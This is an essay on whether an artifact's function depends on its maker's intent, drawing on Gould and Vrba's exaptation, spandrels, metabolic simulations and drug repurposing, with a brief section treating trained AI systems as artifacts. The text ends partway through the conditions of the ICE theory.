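# Exaptation and the functions of artifacts: whether being for something requires original intent, and what follows for AI systems

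## What it means for a thing to have a function

A thing's function is what it is for. A can opener is for opening cans, and a kidney is for filtering blood. People who say this usually mean not only that can openers and kidneys have these effects, but also that the effects are the reason such things are there, and that a can opener that can't open cans has something wrong with it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes such statements true. Part of the argument is about whether artifacts, the things people make, get their functions from their makers, and whether the same account can explain the functions of both can openers and kidneys.

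A. W. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, holds that a fork whose owner scrapes burned food off pots with it every day and never eats with it is still a utensil for carrying solid food to the mouth. Most readers will agree, even though the fork is used only for scrubbing, does it well, and is wanted by its owner for that purpose. If none of this makes it a scrubber, then what makes it an eating utensil must lie outside this kitchen, perhaps with other forks or with the people who designed and copied them. But if manufacturers stiffened the tines, shops stocked forks beside the steel wool and everybody ate with something else, forks would eventually be for scrubbing. Biologists call this kind of shift exaptation, in which a feature takes on a useful role other than the one that first accounted for it.

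Eaton imagines an archaeologist from Mars who visits a ruined Earth and digs up two almost identical objects at sites far apart. By measuring them, dating them and analysing their chemistry, she can rule out trousers and antifreeze, but she will learn hardly anything about what they are, because the best answer to "What is it?" is usually a function. Words like *nutcracker* and *hairbrush* simply state one. What counts as part of a thing also depends on its function. Tyres and a basket both come off a bicycle, but Eaton counts only the tyres as proper parts, since the bicycle needs them to do what bicycles are for. An archaeologist who gets the function wrong will misjudge which of her finds are whole, which are fragments and which are damaged.

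### Effect, use, capacity, function and goal

Several neighbouring notions are easy to confuse with function.

Suppose a steel belt buckle stops a bullet and saves its wearer's life. Stopping the bullet is a lucky *effect* of the buckle, not its function. Eaton, who takes the example from the philosopher Larry Wright, remarks that an archaeologist who knew only of this episode and catalogued the buckle as a bullet stopper would be badly mistaken.

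A *use* is an effect that somebody deliberately gets out of a thing, as the cook does when she cleans pots with her fork. The function of a thing cannot just be whatever people mostly do with it. Eaton cites a survey that found people lose three in every ten paper clips and use only one in ten to hold papers together, yet holding papers together is still what paper clips are for.

A *capacity* is something a thing could do, whether or not it ever does it. A clothespin can close a bag of rice even if nobody has ever tried. A thing's function is more than a capacity, although capacities would explain how so many things can have functions they never perform. Eaton's kitchen fire extinguisher has never put out a fire, and it is natural to say that it has its function because it could. But it could also prop open a door, and that is not its function. An extinguisher with a jammed valve can't put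 out fires, yet it is still for putting out fires, which is why its owner has reason to complain.

A fire extinguisher has a function even when it hangs unused on the wall or is jammed. A thing can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most shotgun pellets hit nothing, for example, but their function is still to hit the target.

A *goal*, by contrast, is an outcome that a system organises its own behaviour to bring about. We can tell that the cook has the goal of a clean pot because she adjusts when things go wrong. If the fork bends, she picks up a spoon, and if the spoon fails, she leaves the pot to soak. The fork makes no such adjustments, so it has a function but no goal. The cook herself may well have no function, setting aside religious views about human purpose.

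### Malfunction, and the type behind the specimen

A spoon with a hole in it is broken because it should be able to carry soup and cannot, even if it still scrubs pots as well as any other spoon. A pebble cannot carry soup either, but it is not broken, because there is nothing it should be able to do. Any theory of function has to distinguish malfunctioning from having no function at all.

The "should" here is normative, meaning that it sets a standard, though not a moral one. Eaton follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who remarked that a normative term need only mark some measure from which actual things can depart. For example, someone can call a blunt guillotine defective without wishing it were sharper. Philosophers call what a thing is supposed to do in this sense its *proper function*, whether or not it ever does it.

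Christopher Boorse, another philosopher of biology, maintains that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton replies, persuasively, by asking what "repair" could mean other than putting the thing back into a state in which it can do what it is for. A defender of Boorse might answer that repairing a thing means making it do what its owner wants. But then the cook who files her fork's tines into better scrapers has repaired it, which seems wrong, because she has altered it. Articles that leave the factory deformed are also a problem for Boorse, since they never had a working state to return to.

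A spoon that never worked can still have a function. The usual explanation is that functions belong primarily to *types* of thing and only derivatively to the individual specimens, or *tokens*, of a type. This spoon is for eating with because it is a spoon. The same explanation covers the unused extinguisher and the fork in the kitchen, whose use as a scrubber is a fact about that one fork and not about forks as a type.

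Eaton accepts this much, but she points out that it leaves open how the type gets its function. The type cannot get its function from what most of its members do, since only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together. The account also risks circularity. The Martian archaeologist needs to know her object's type to learn its function, but people sort artifacts into types largely by function. Something other than the function itself must therefore determine which type an object belongs to, and the main theories disagree about what that is.

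### What a theory of function has to do

Eaton sets out five requirements for an adequate theory of artifact function. They make a convenient standard for judging the theories.

1. *It should be explanatory.* It should say why the thing exists at all, and why it has the shape and material that it has.
2. *It should be historically accurate.* It has to fit the ways in which people actually make and use things, now and in the past.
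3. *It should be open to change.* Carmakers fitted a socket for cigarette lighters, and drivers now mostly plug other devices into it. A theory should allow for such shifts and explain them.
4. *It should be naturalistic.* It should agree with the best available science, archaeology included, and draw on it.
5. *It should be normative.* It should identify something the thing is supposed to do, so that one can credit unused things with functions, set aside lucky effects and eccentric uses, and recognise a malfunction.

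The last two requirements are in tension. Purposes most plainly belong to agents, and a car bumper is not an agent. Saying that it exists to absorb a collision seems either to attribute a mind to it or to explain a present object by a future event that may never happen. The industrial designer David Pye concluded that there are no activities proper to things; if there were, he wrote, Newton might have been expected to notice. Eaton thinks an account can meet both requirements by basing the standard on the thing's past, which requires neither a mind in the object nor backward causation.

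She is not neutral, since she has her own theory to defend. She reads the fourth requirement as ruling out the view that a maker's intentions fix a function, because only something like magic could put a goal into a lump of metal. A defender of that view may reply that intentions are as natural as anything else about people, and that an object can be related to someone's intention without anything entering the object. It is therefore safer to read the requirement as ruling out magic, but not the view that makers' intentions fix functions.

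Eaton's list of five should also include the novel prototype, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact* treats as a serious problem. Suppose an inventor builds the first device of its kind and it does not work. It has no predecessors and has never performed successfully, yet it seems to be for something, since otherwise there would be nothing for it to fail at.

### Nature, craft and the definition of an artifact

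The contrast between things with makers and things without is much older than the debate about function. In the *Physics*, written around 350 BCE, Aristotle distinguishes natural things from crafted things by where the source of change lies. Animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire have an internal principle of motion and rest, where motion includes growth, decay and alteration. A bed or a coat, considered as a bed or a coat, has no such principle and changes only as its material changes. Aristotle repeats an example from the earlier thinker Antiphon, who said that if a buried bed rotted and put out a shoot, what came up would be wood, not a bed. Human beings produce other human beings, but a carpenter has to make each bed.

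Aristotle adds that for a thing to exist by nature, the source of change must belong to it because of what it is. A doctor who cures himself is both the source of the cure and the patient, but only by coincidence, because being a patient is not what gives him the art of medicine. In the crafts, Aristotle observes, people make their material "with a view to the function", and he gives the user much of the authority. The helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, while the maker knows which wood to choose and how to work it.

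Philosophy's standard definition of an artifact, an object intentionally made for a purpose, descends from this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the definition into three conditions. The making must be intentional, which excludes the shavings that fall from a woodcarver's knife. It must modify some material, which excludes a stick picked up and thrown for a dog. And it must serve a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when somebody idly tears up a sheet of paper. Objects in this sense need not be solid, so software and musical performances may also qualify.

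None of the three conditions has a sharp boundary. People walking between a kitchen and a vegetable garden will wear a path that nobody meant to make, and it may be indistinguishable from one made on purpose. An unworked stone used as a hammer begins to chip at the first blow and ends up round. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from such continuums that "artifact" has no useful definition as a theoretical term. Archaeologists, who care as much about a discarded flint chip as about the scraper it came from, mostly manage without a strict definition.

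For the question of function, the blurring matters less than a gap in the definition. The definition requires that a maker had some purpose, but it leaves open whether that purpose is the thing's function. The socket in the car qualifies as an artifact because someone made it to light cigarettes, but we can accept this and still ask what the socket is for today.

Philosophers have proposed three main sources of function. Intentionalists hold that a thing is for whatever its makers, or in some versions its users, intend it to do. Etiological theorists hold that a thing is for the past effect that explains why things of its kind exist or persist. Others base function on what people now do with a thing or what it now contributes to a larger system, as a spam filter contributes to an email system.

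### How a machine-learning system comes to be

The spam filter example comes from Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which counts AI systems as artifacts, like spoons and satellites. They fit the standard definition because people make them deliberately and for purposes, but the way people make them is unusual. Programmers write out the instructions that an ordinary program follows. In machine learning, developers set up a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*, and run a *training* procedure that changes the weights so that the outputs score better on some measure, the *training objective*. In *supervised learning*, the examples come with correct answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In *reinforcement learning*, it rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International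 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers combine these methods to build a general-purpose *model*, the trained network itself. They begin with *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. They then train it further for narrower purposes, which is called *fine-tuning*. This may use a specialised collection, such as radiological images, or reinforcement learning in which the rewards depend on human preferences or on whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers combine the finished model with an interface, filters and other software to make a *system*, and *deployment* means making that system available for its intended use. The company that deploys a system may not have trained the model, as when a firm builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model.

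Developers do not write the inner workings of such a model by hand. Anthropic, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says that its models learn their own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable" to the developers. The developers chose the data and the objective, but they mostly cannot say what each part of the model is for, as a clockmaker can of the wheels she put in a clock for a reason. The model as a whole can also have several differing purposes. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes the objective in training from the objective in deployment, and both from what an institution wants and what a user actually intends. The rival theories of function agree about forks in ordinary cases and disagree in odd ones, but they may disagree even about the ordinary case of a model that developers trained to predict text and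 a shop then installed to handle complaints. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), list some possible sources of an AI system's purpose without choosing among them: its designers' intentions, some equivalent for the system of what survival is for a wasp, or the goals of the human and the AI taken together as one system.

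## Exaptation in living things and in technology

Darwin already knew of cases of exaptation, but the word dates from 1982. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba coined it in *Exaptation* because biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses and often confusing them. In the narrower sense, which George Williams had defended in 1966, an adaptation is a feature that natural selection built for the role it now plays. In the broader sense, which Walter Bock preferred, it is any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce today, whatever its history.

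Darwin's case was the skull of a young mammal. Its bones have not yet fused, and the gaps between them, called sutures, help the head through the birth canal. Darwin inferred in 1859 that the sutures came from the general laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them, because young birds and reptiles have sutures too and only have to break out of an egg. He thought the sutures might be indispensable for mammal birth but declined to call them an adaptation for it, although they are one under Bock's definition.

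### The scheme and its terms

Gould and Vrba keep "adaptation" for Williams's narrower sense. An *exaptation* is a feature that evolved for some other role, or for none, and was later "co-opted" for its current useful role. Co-option here means only that the feature came to serve the new role, without anyone deciding that it should. Gould and Vrba propose the name *aptation* for Bock's broad class, which includes every feature that now contributes to fitness. Biologists can find out by observation and experiment whether a feature is an aptation, but they have to reconstruct its past to learn whether it is an adaptation or an exaptation.

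An exaptation begins either as an adaptation for something else or as a *nonaptation*, a feature that selection never directly produced.

| History of the feature | Name for the feature | Name for what it usefully does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection shaped it for its current role | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for another role, and it later took on the current one | Exaptation | Effect |
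| Selection did not directly produce it, and it later took on a useful role | Exaptation | Effect |

The features in all three rows are aptations. Gould and Vrba illustrate the terms with a history of feathers that many palaeontologists then favoured, without claiming that the history is correct.

In the first stage, an ancestor of birds evolves feathers because they keep it warm, so the basic design of the feather is an adaptation for insulation. In the second stage, the animal also uses its feathered arms to catch insects. The basic feather is an exaptation for this new role. Selection then favours larger feathers and an arrangement along the arm that traps insects better, and these changes are adaptations for catching insects. In the third stage, the animal begins to fly. The large arm feathers are now exaptations for flight, while later changes to the skeleton, the feathers and the control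 of the muscles are adaptations for it.

The black heron of Africa represents a fourth stage. It stands in shallow water and spreads its wings forward into a canopy, which shades the water so that the heron can see small fish. Its wings seem no different from those of closely related species that do not hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The posture, however, appears to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba class the changes in nerve and muscle behind it as adaptations for fishing.

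Whether a wing is an adaptation or an exaptation therefore depends on which part and which role is meant. The same feather is an adaptation for one role and an exaptation for another, and a single useful act, such as the heron's fishing, may depend on both adaptations and exaptations.

Some of Bock's supporters preferred his definition because history is hard to recover. Gould and Vrba replied that it is hard but not hopeless, and that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would decide the case of feathers. Fossil evidence since then largely supports their view. Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. That rules out flight as the first use, though the actual first use is still a matter of speculation.

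### Functions and effects

"Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects," Gould and Vrba write. By this rule, a use counts as a function only if selection built the feature for that use. It matters more to the theory of function than the new word "exaptation" does. Gould and Vrba base the rule on Williams, who separated a feature's function from its fortuitous effects. Insulation was a function of the first feathers, but the shade under a heron's wing is only an effect of the wing, even though it helps the heron catch fish.

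This puts very different things into one class. The belt buckle that stopped a bullet had its lucky effect once, while skull sutures help at mammalian births in every generation. If the sutures are indispensable, mammals whose skull bones fused too early would leave fewer descendants, and selection would be keeping the sutures open because they ease birth, even though it did not first produce them for that. Gould and Vrba mention only the selection that builds a trait, and they do not argue that the selection that maintains it is irrelevant. They say that they are following biologists' ordinary usage, and they acknowledge that Bock uses "function" somewhat differently. Their rule is therefore safer to read as a proposal about how to talk than as a discovery that origin determines what a thing is for. The historical theories of function still have to explain when a co-opted use becomes a proper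 function.

The human brain is the hardest case for the rule. Gould and Vrba accept that selection built the brain for some complex set of tasks, but they hold that most of what it now does to help people survive is exaptation. By their rule, most of the brain's useful work would then be effect, not function. Reading is an obvious candidate, since writing is too recent for selection to have built the brain for it. Yet when a stroke leaves someone unable to read, a neurologist will say that something has gone wrong in the brain, and malfunction is supposed to imply function. A defender of the rule could answer that the stroke damaged older abilities that reading depends on and that selection did build.

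### Why "preadaptation" had to go

Biologists already had the word *preadaptation* for some of these cases. In 1871 St George Mivart, a critic of Darwin, asked how selection could produce a complex organ when its first stages, like a wing too small for flight, would be useless. The Darwinian answer is that the early stages did something else, such as keeping the animal warm, and biologists called such a structure a preadaptation for its later use.

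The answer is sound, but the word *preadaptation* suggests that the structure was getting ready for its future. Textbooks introduced it with an apology. Gould and Vrba quote one biologist who said that using the word without an immediate explanation could produce "a wave of nausea" in colleagues. They also object that if an adaptation is a feature that selection built for its current role, then a feature that now insulates cannot already be an adaptation for flying. They suggest *preaptation* for a feature that could serve a later role but does not yet do so. The feathers of a running dinosaur were preaptations for flight, and they became exaptations when its descendants began to fly.

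Animal genomes contain many repeated stretches of DNA, and some biologists had explained them by saying that evolution needs spare copies, which can change freely while the original keeps working. Spare copies may well have been important in this way, but Gould and Vrba point out that a future benefit cannot cause a present thing to exist. They prefer the suggestion that some stretches of DNA copy themselves and spread because nothing stops them, as long as they do the organism no noticeable harm. The copies would then be nonaptations, and any that later became useful would be exaptations.

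### Spandrels

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, published three years before the paper on exaptation, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each. In their account, biologists explain a less than ideal trait as a compromise between competing demands, so even the imperfection counts as a result of adaptation.

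The spandrels of the title are in St Mark's in Venice. They are the tapering triangular spaces left over between four arches when a builder sets a round dome on them. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, describes how well the decoration suits these spaces. The four spandrels under the main dome hold the four evangelists, each with a biblical river below. The triangles were there because of the arches, not to hold the evangelists, and the artists made use of them. Critics have objected that the spandrels are adaptations. Gould grants that it is sensible to fill the gaps, since otherwise the rain would come in, but he denies that anyone chose the triangular shape for its own sake.

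In biology, then, a *spandrel* is a feature that arose as a by-product of something else. It becomes an exaptation only when it takes on a useful role, by the route in the last row of the table. Gould and Vrba cared most about this route. They say they would not have written the paper if all exaptations had begun as adaptations for something else, because a tidier version of "preadaptation" would have been enough. Later accounts did not always keep this point. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, define an exaptation as an adaptation for one purpose that now serves another, which leaves spandrels out.

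The spotted hyena is Gould and Vrba's most detailed example. The female has a clitoris as large as the male's penis, and a false scrotum. When two hyenas of the same clan meet after a time apart, they stand head to tail and sniff each other's genitals. Hans Kruuk, the leading authority on the species, could think of no other purpose for the female's anatomy and inferred that it had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba propose instead that the ceremony came after the anatomy. Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. Selection may have produced this difference by raising females' levels of androgens, the hormones that produce male characteristics, and these would also enlarge the clitoris, whether or not that was useful.

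In 1979, Racey and Skinner found no difference in androgen levels between male and female spotted hyenas. In the two other species they compared, females have much lower levels than males, do not dominate them and have ordinary genitals. This fits the by-product history but does not prove it. Gould and Vrba concede that selection may instead have raised androgens for the sake of the ceremony, with large, dominant females as the by-product. The case still counts against Kruuk's inference, because the use of the anatomy in the ceremony is equally good evidence for both histories.

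### Is every adaptation an exaptation?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the new term is not useful. Larson, Stephens and colleagues summarise his argument in *Exapting Exaptation* (2013). Every trait is a modified version of some earlier trait, and if one goes back far enough, the earlier trait did something else or nothing at all. Every adaptation is therefore also an exaptation, so the new term does not separate some adaptations from others.

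Gould and Vrba had already given most of a reply. They distinguish a *primary exaptation*, an old structure when it takes on a new role, from the *secondary adaptations* through which selection later improves it for that role. The order of the bones in a four-legged animal's limb is an exaptation for walking on land, since the limb had that order before anything walked. Many details of the limb's shape and musculature are secondary adaptations for walking. Even if Dennett's premise is true of every limb and every wing, we can still ask which of their features came before the new role and which came because of it, so the term "exaptation" is not redundant.

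This reply makes "exaptation" a name for a stage or a component, so the term gives little help to biologists who want to classify whole organs. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form (2015)*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, makes this point with penguins. Their wings are flying wings that selection modified for swimming, and the earliest known penguins were already flightless swimmers, though less modified than later ones. The post concludes that adaptive modification covers all this and that a change of role needs no special term. That seems right for the penguin's wing as a whole, but the heron's wing is harder to describe this way because it has a new use and, as far as anyone can tell, no modification.

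Larson and colleagues raise a difficulty that the reply does not remove. Most traits serve several purposes at once, and the importance of each can shift gradually across places and over time. Feathers may have gone on insulating while they slowly became more important for flight. If so, there was no moment of co-option and no clear point at which secondary adaptation began. The boundary is therefore vague, though some cases still fall clearly on one side or the other.

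### Capacities that nothing selected

Examples like these cannot show how common exaptation is. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) chose to study metabolism because they could count exaptations in it. Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions by which a cell turns food into the molecules it is made of.

Biochemists know of more than 5,000 such reactions, and any one organism uses only some of them. A metabolism can therefore be represented as a list that records whether the organism has each known reaction. Given the list, a standard method called flux balance analysis predicts whether the network could make all 63 of the study's essential building blocks from a single carbon source, such as glucose. If it could, the network is *viable* on that source.

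Barve and Wagner started with the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly changed its reactions at random, requiring only that it stay viable on glucose. By repeating this process, they obtained 500 networks that were random except for being viable on glucose. They then tested each network on 49 other carbon sources, which had played no part in the selection.

Of the 500 networks, 96 per cent could live on at least one other source. The average was 4.86 additional sources, and more than a third of the networks could live on six or more. The paper's abstract mentions "up to 44" other sources for glucose, but that is a maximum, not a typical figure. Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure for each of the other 49 sources, with 500 networks for each. Glucose was unremarkable, since 18 sources gave a higher average. Networks that had to live on acetate could use 9.75 others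 on average, while those that had to live on adenosine could use only 0.27. Networks with more reactions had more unselected abilities.

Chemical closeness explains some of this. A metabolic network that can sustain life on one substance is more likely to sustain it on another if few reactions separate the two. The correlation is loose (about −0.4) because metabolism contains so many alternative pathways. The main cause is complexity, since a set of reactions large enough to do one difficult thing can usually do several others.

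These results come from simulations, and Barve and Wagner list what the simulations leave out. They assumed that a cell can always get the new food through its membrane, which would not always be true. Selection in the wild also favours more than the mere ability to survive, although they found that networks with high growth rates had even more latent abilities. Outside researchers told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the work was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in this system.

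The simulations counted an organism's capacities to live on foods it never meets. Such a capacity is not yet useful, so in Gould and Vrba's terms it is a nonaptation, and it will become an exaptation only if the food arrives and the organism comes to depend on it. The paper uses the term "potential exaptations". Wagner was less careful when he told the Santa Fe Institute that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold", because his simulations showed this only for potential exaptations.

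Even so, if by-products of selection are as common as the simulations suggest, an organism's present ability, even a valuable one, is poor evidence of what its ancestors were selected to do. When researchers bred *Pseudomonas putida* in the laboratory to grow better on the sugar xylose, the resulting strains used arabinose, a different plant sugar, just as efficiently, though the ancestral strain could not use it at all. A microbiologist who found one of these strains flourishing on arabinose might mistakenly conclude that its ancestors had evolved to eat it.

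### Foresight and technology

Biologists have made little use of the word "exaptation". Larson and colleagues counted papers in evolutionary biology from 1993 to 2012 and found that the use of "exapt" and its derivatives had declined since 1997 relative to "adapt" and its derivatives. Historians of technology adopted the word more enthusiastically, and they have many examples. The magnetron, a component of radar, became the central part of the microwave oven. Padding developed for aircraft became memory foam. In Trinidad, carnival performers made steel drums out of 55-gallon oil containers. A member of Larson's team saw farmers in France using old horseshoes to fasten gates after tractors had replaced their horses.

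Larson and colleagues attribute the difference to foresight. Natural selection has none, and it works on traits that are usually under several pressures at once, so it is often impossible to tell what a trait was first for and when that changed. People who make or adapt a tool usually have a purpose in mind, which makes it much easier to separate the tool's original function (what people first selected it for) from its current effect (why they keep it).

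Intended and unintended changes of function occur in both biology and culture. Languages sometimes retain pieces of grammar that have lost their purpose, and speakers use these inconsistently for generations until they acquire a new one without anybody intending it. Farmers have deliberately given biological traits a use by breeding pigs for coat colours that would be no advantage in the wild. Larson and colleagues therefore use intention to distinguish exaptation from adaptation. They would call everything that results from blind selection "adaptation", and keep "exaptation" for cases in which someone deliberately and unambiguously reassigns a function.

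Under this proposal, feathers, sutures and the hyena would no longer be exaptations, though Gould and Vrba invented the word to describe such cases. The proposal also assumes that an intention is enough to reassign a function, a point on which theories of artifact function disagree. A fork used as a scraper is still a fork. Similarly, a farmer who hangs a horseshoe on a gate has given it a new use, but it is much less clear whether he has changed what it is for.

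Foresight also explains less about technology than it may seem to. The microwave oven began in 1945, when Percy Spencer, an engineer at the radar manufacturer Raytheon, found that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket. Nobody had foreseen that magnetrons could cook. Raytheon then deliberately modified the device for cooking and put the first oven on sale in 1947. Perhaps original functions are easier to identify in technology because people record them in patents, advertisements and instruction manuals, which exist for magnetrons but not for feathers.

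### New uses for approved drugs

Medicines have the best records, because a regulator approves each one for stated uses before it goes on sale. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) used those records in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* to make what they believe is the first measurement of exaptation in any industry.

To find a criterion for exaptation, they tested their intuitions on the cake pan, the ancestor of the frisbee. A designer who merely imagines a cake pan as a flying toy has not exapted it, and the same is true of an inventor who redesigns the pan as a frisbee but never sells one. Exaptation does occur if shops sell ordinary cake pans as flying discs and people buy them, or if a frisbee creates a new market. Children who throw cake pans at each other are a doubtful case. The principle is that demand takes the place of biological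 fitness. Exaptation occurs when a population of users begins to choose a thing for something other than its original function, so that its market changes or a new one appears, regardless of what any individual intended.

Andriani and colleagues applied this to 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1998 and 2000. For each drug they identified its *entry uses*, those for which it first came onto the market, taking them from another country if that country had approved the drug earlier. They then searched a commercial database for every effective use that had emerged by 2013. Many were off-label, meaning that doctors may prescribe the drug for them although the regulator has not approved them and the manufacturer may not advertise them.

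Not every new use is an exaptation, since a drug for one infection may simply work on a similar one. To measure how far a new use was from the original, the researchers located the old and new diseases in a standard medical classification, which divides 17 general classes into smaller and smaller groups. Tolcapone, for example, entered the market as a treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it for depression, which belongs to a different general class. But the classification can mislead, because a drug that relieves pain in cancer patients may appear under cancer, as though it attacked tumours. Two coders therefore also examined each pair of uses, considering how the drug works and the nature of the disease. The researchers also searched the medical literature and excluded 26 uses that had been published before the drug came onto the market, because these were not later discoveries.

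They found 430 new uses and classed 179 of them, about 42 per cent, as exaptive. (Their comparison of the two methods gives 182, but the difference does not affect the result.) They based this count on case-by-case examination, which they preferred to using distance in the classification alone. Distance alone would have yielded 224 exaptations, a little over half of the new uses.

The exaptations were also very unevenly distributed. The average was 2.2 per drug, but 46 of the 83 drugs had none and one had 45, a quarter of the total. If all of that drug's new uses were exaptive, the share for the other 82 would be about 35 per cent. The study also found that about 95 per cent of the radical new uses, those that treated a disease with little or no previous treatment, were exaptive. This finding calls for the same caution, because radical uses made up only 4.6 per cent of the 430 new uses, or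 about 20 cases, and seven of those were uses of thalidomide.

Thalidomide came onto the market in Germany in 1956 as a sedative, and its makers withdrew it in 1962 because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. Two years later a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a patient with an agonising complication of leprosy, hoping to let him rest, and the complication itself disappeared. Doctors have since used the drug against conditions associated with AIDS and against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Sheskin intended only the old use, sedation. He discovered the new one by accident, and only then could doctors prescribe thalidomide for leprosy on purpose. If exaptation required a deliberate reassignment, as Larson and colleagues propose, it would date from those later prescriptions. Andriani and colleagues would date it from the demand that followed.

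The study covers only new uses that require no modification of the drug, so its drugs resemble the heron's wing more than the penguin's. Dennett's objection barely applies to them, because there are no secondary adaptations to confuse with the original co-option. For the same reason, the study cannot settle what the drugs are for. Andriani and colleagues call the new uses "functions", whereas Gould and Vrba would have called them "effects", and the study's criterion would give the same count of 179 under either term.

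## Function from the maker's intention

Raytheon's engineers built an oven around the magnetron because they wanted to heat food. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, whom Eaton quotes, holds that this intention determines what a microwave oven is for, and that we can learn its function by asking the engineers. Eaton thinks this view, called intentionalism, is wrong, but she reports that it is dominant among writers on function who discuss artifacts at all.

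*Doing Things with Things* separates two claims that intentionalism combines. The first is that artifacts have no functions without somebody's intentions, and the second is that the designer's intention is enough. The first is fairly easy to defend. Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher who wrote on everyday objects, imagined a cosmic ray that strikes a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and turns it red with white lettering. It looks like a stop sign, but she denied that it is one, because nobody made it to stop traffic. A theorist who bases function on copying would agree that the sheet isn't for stopping traffic, since nobody copied it from anything. The dispute is mostly about whether the designer's intention is enough.

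### Hope, acceptance and the concept of a kind

Karen Neander defended the bolder claim in 1991 by contrasting designers with natural selection. Selection has no foresight, so wings came to be for flying only over a long history in which birds with working wings left more descendants. Designers have foresight, so the things they design can have functions without such a history. Neander wrote that it is enough if the designer "believes or hopes" that the thing will do what she wants and chooses it for that reason. Since hope is enough, the designer need not be right, or even confident.

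John Searle calls the functions that people impose on things *agentive*, in contrast to the functions of hearts and wings. Some agentive functions depend on what the thing is made of, as a hammer drives nails because it is hard and heavy. Others, which Searle calls *status functions*, depend little on the material. A gold ingot and a bitcoin can both be money, but only because people collectively accept them as money. Money is a strong case for intentionalism, since no one could tell what a banknote is for by examining its fibres. It also complicates Neander's picture of a lone designer, because someone who prints notes and hopes that others will accept them has not yet made money. Neander could still say that the notes are for paying with.

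What a thing is for may therefore differ from what kind of thing it is, and Amie Thomasson's account concerns kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an object belongs to an artifact kind, such as *spoon*, only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. The maker must have a substantive concept of what spoons are, which must largely match that of some earlier makers of spoons, if there were any. She must also try to realise that concept by giving the object the relevant features. These can include structure, as in *tripod*, and how people are supposed to treat the thing, as well as function. People wipe up spills with both sponges and paper towels, for example, but they rinse a sponge and throw a paper towel away.

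Thomasson's condition offers a way out of the Martian archaeologist's circle, in which one must know an artifact's type to learn its function and its function to learn its type. Under this condition, the maker's concept fixes the type. A spoon that left the factory with a hole in it is a spoon because its makers were trying to make one and mostly succeeded. But the condition is not a theory of function, and its requirement of success makes it less useful to intentionalists. A first attempt at a flying machine that never leaves the ground may not count as an aeroplane. To say that it was nevertheless for flying, an intentionalist needs something like Neander's condition.

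### Things that never work

Intentionalists can explain how a new prototype could have a function even if it does not work. Suppose the blade of the first can opener skids off the lid and its inventor takes it back to her bench. On their view, the device is already for opening cans because she meant it to be. An opponent must either deny that the device has a function or give intention some role. Ruth Millikan, whose theory otherwise depends on a history of copying, gave it one by letting a device derive a function from the intention behind it. Denying the function is not absurd, however, because the inventor's goal explains equally well why she went back to her bench, even if her device did not yet have a function.

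It is much harder to deny a function to things that people keep making for generations even though they never work. The philosopher Beth Preston calls the functions of such things *phantom functions*. The usual example is a fertility talisman, and Juvshik, in *Artifactualization without Physical Modification*, mentions the beaked masks of the seventeenth century, which were supposed to keep off plague. Craftsmen copied these things many times, but theories that base function on copying usually require that people copy a thing because it has worked. Amulets, religious objects and ineffective medicines are so common that it would be strange if none of them were for what people think they are for. On Neander's view, talismans do have a function, because their makers believe or hope that the talismans will bring children.

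A woman who bought a fertility talisman and remained childless would complain that it hadn't worked, however much it had comforted her. This counts against the objection that the talisman is really for comfort. A dishonest maker is a more serious difficulty for Neander. A trader who carves talismans he knows to be useless neither believes nor hopes that they will bring children, yet they seem to be for fertility just as much as an honest carver's are. Their function would then have to come from the intentions of the buyers, or of the people who began the practice, rather than the maker's.

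### From intentions to use plans

The most detailed theory in this family comes from the philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. They think a bare intention is too indeterminate, and start instead with the *use plan*, a series of actions, including the deliberate handling of an object, by which someone means to reach a goal. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) remarks that it is unclear whether people act in accordance with a designer's intentions merely by buying her product.

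To drive a car, one opens the door, starts the engine and releases the handbrake. One can check the fuel before or after fastening the seat belt, but must press the clutch before changing gear. The steps in the plan and their order depend on the goal, so somebody who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage has no reason to release the handbrake.

A *designer*, in this theory, is anyone who constructs a use plan and communicates it to others. Designers often also describe a new object that the plan requires, but a plan may use only things that already exist. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) then states when a person is justified in calling a capacity of an object its function. Such a claim is always relative to a use plan and to an account, which is the evidence the person relies on. It must meet three conditions, whose initials give the ICE theory its name.

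- *Intention.* She believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- *Causal role.* She can justify both beliefs from the account.
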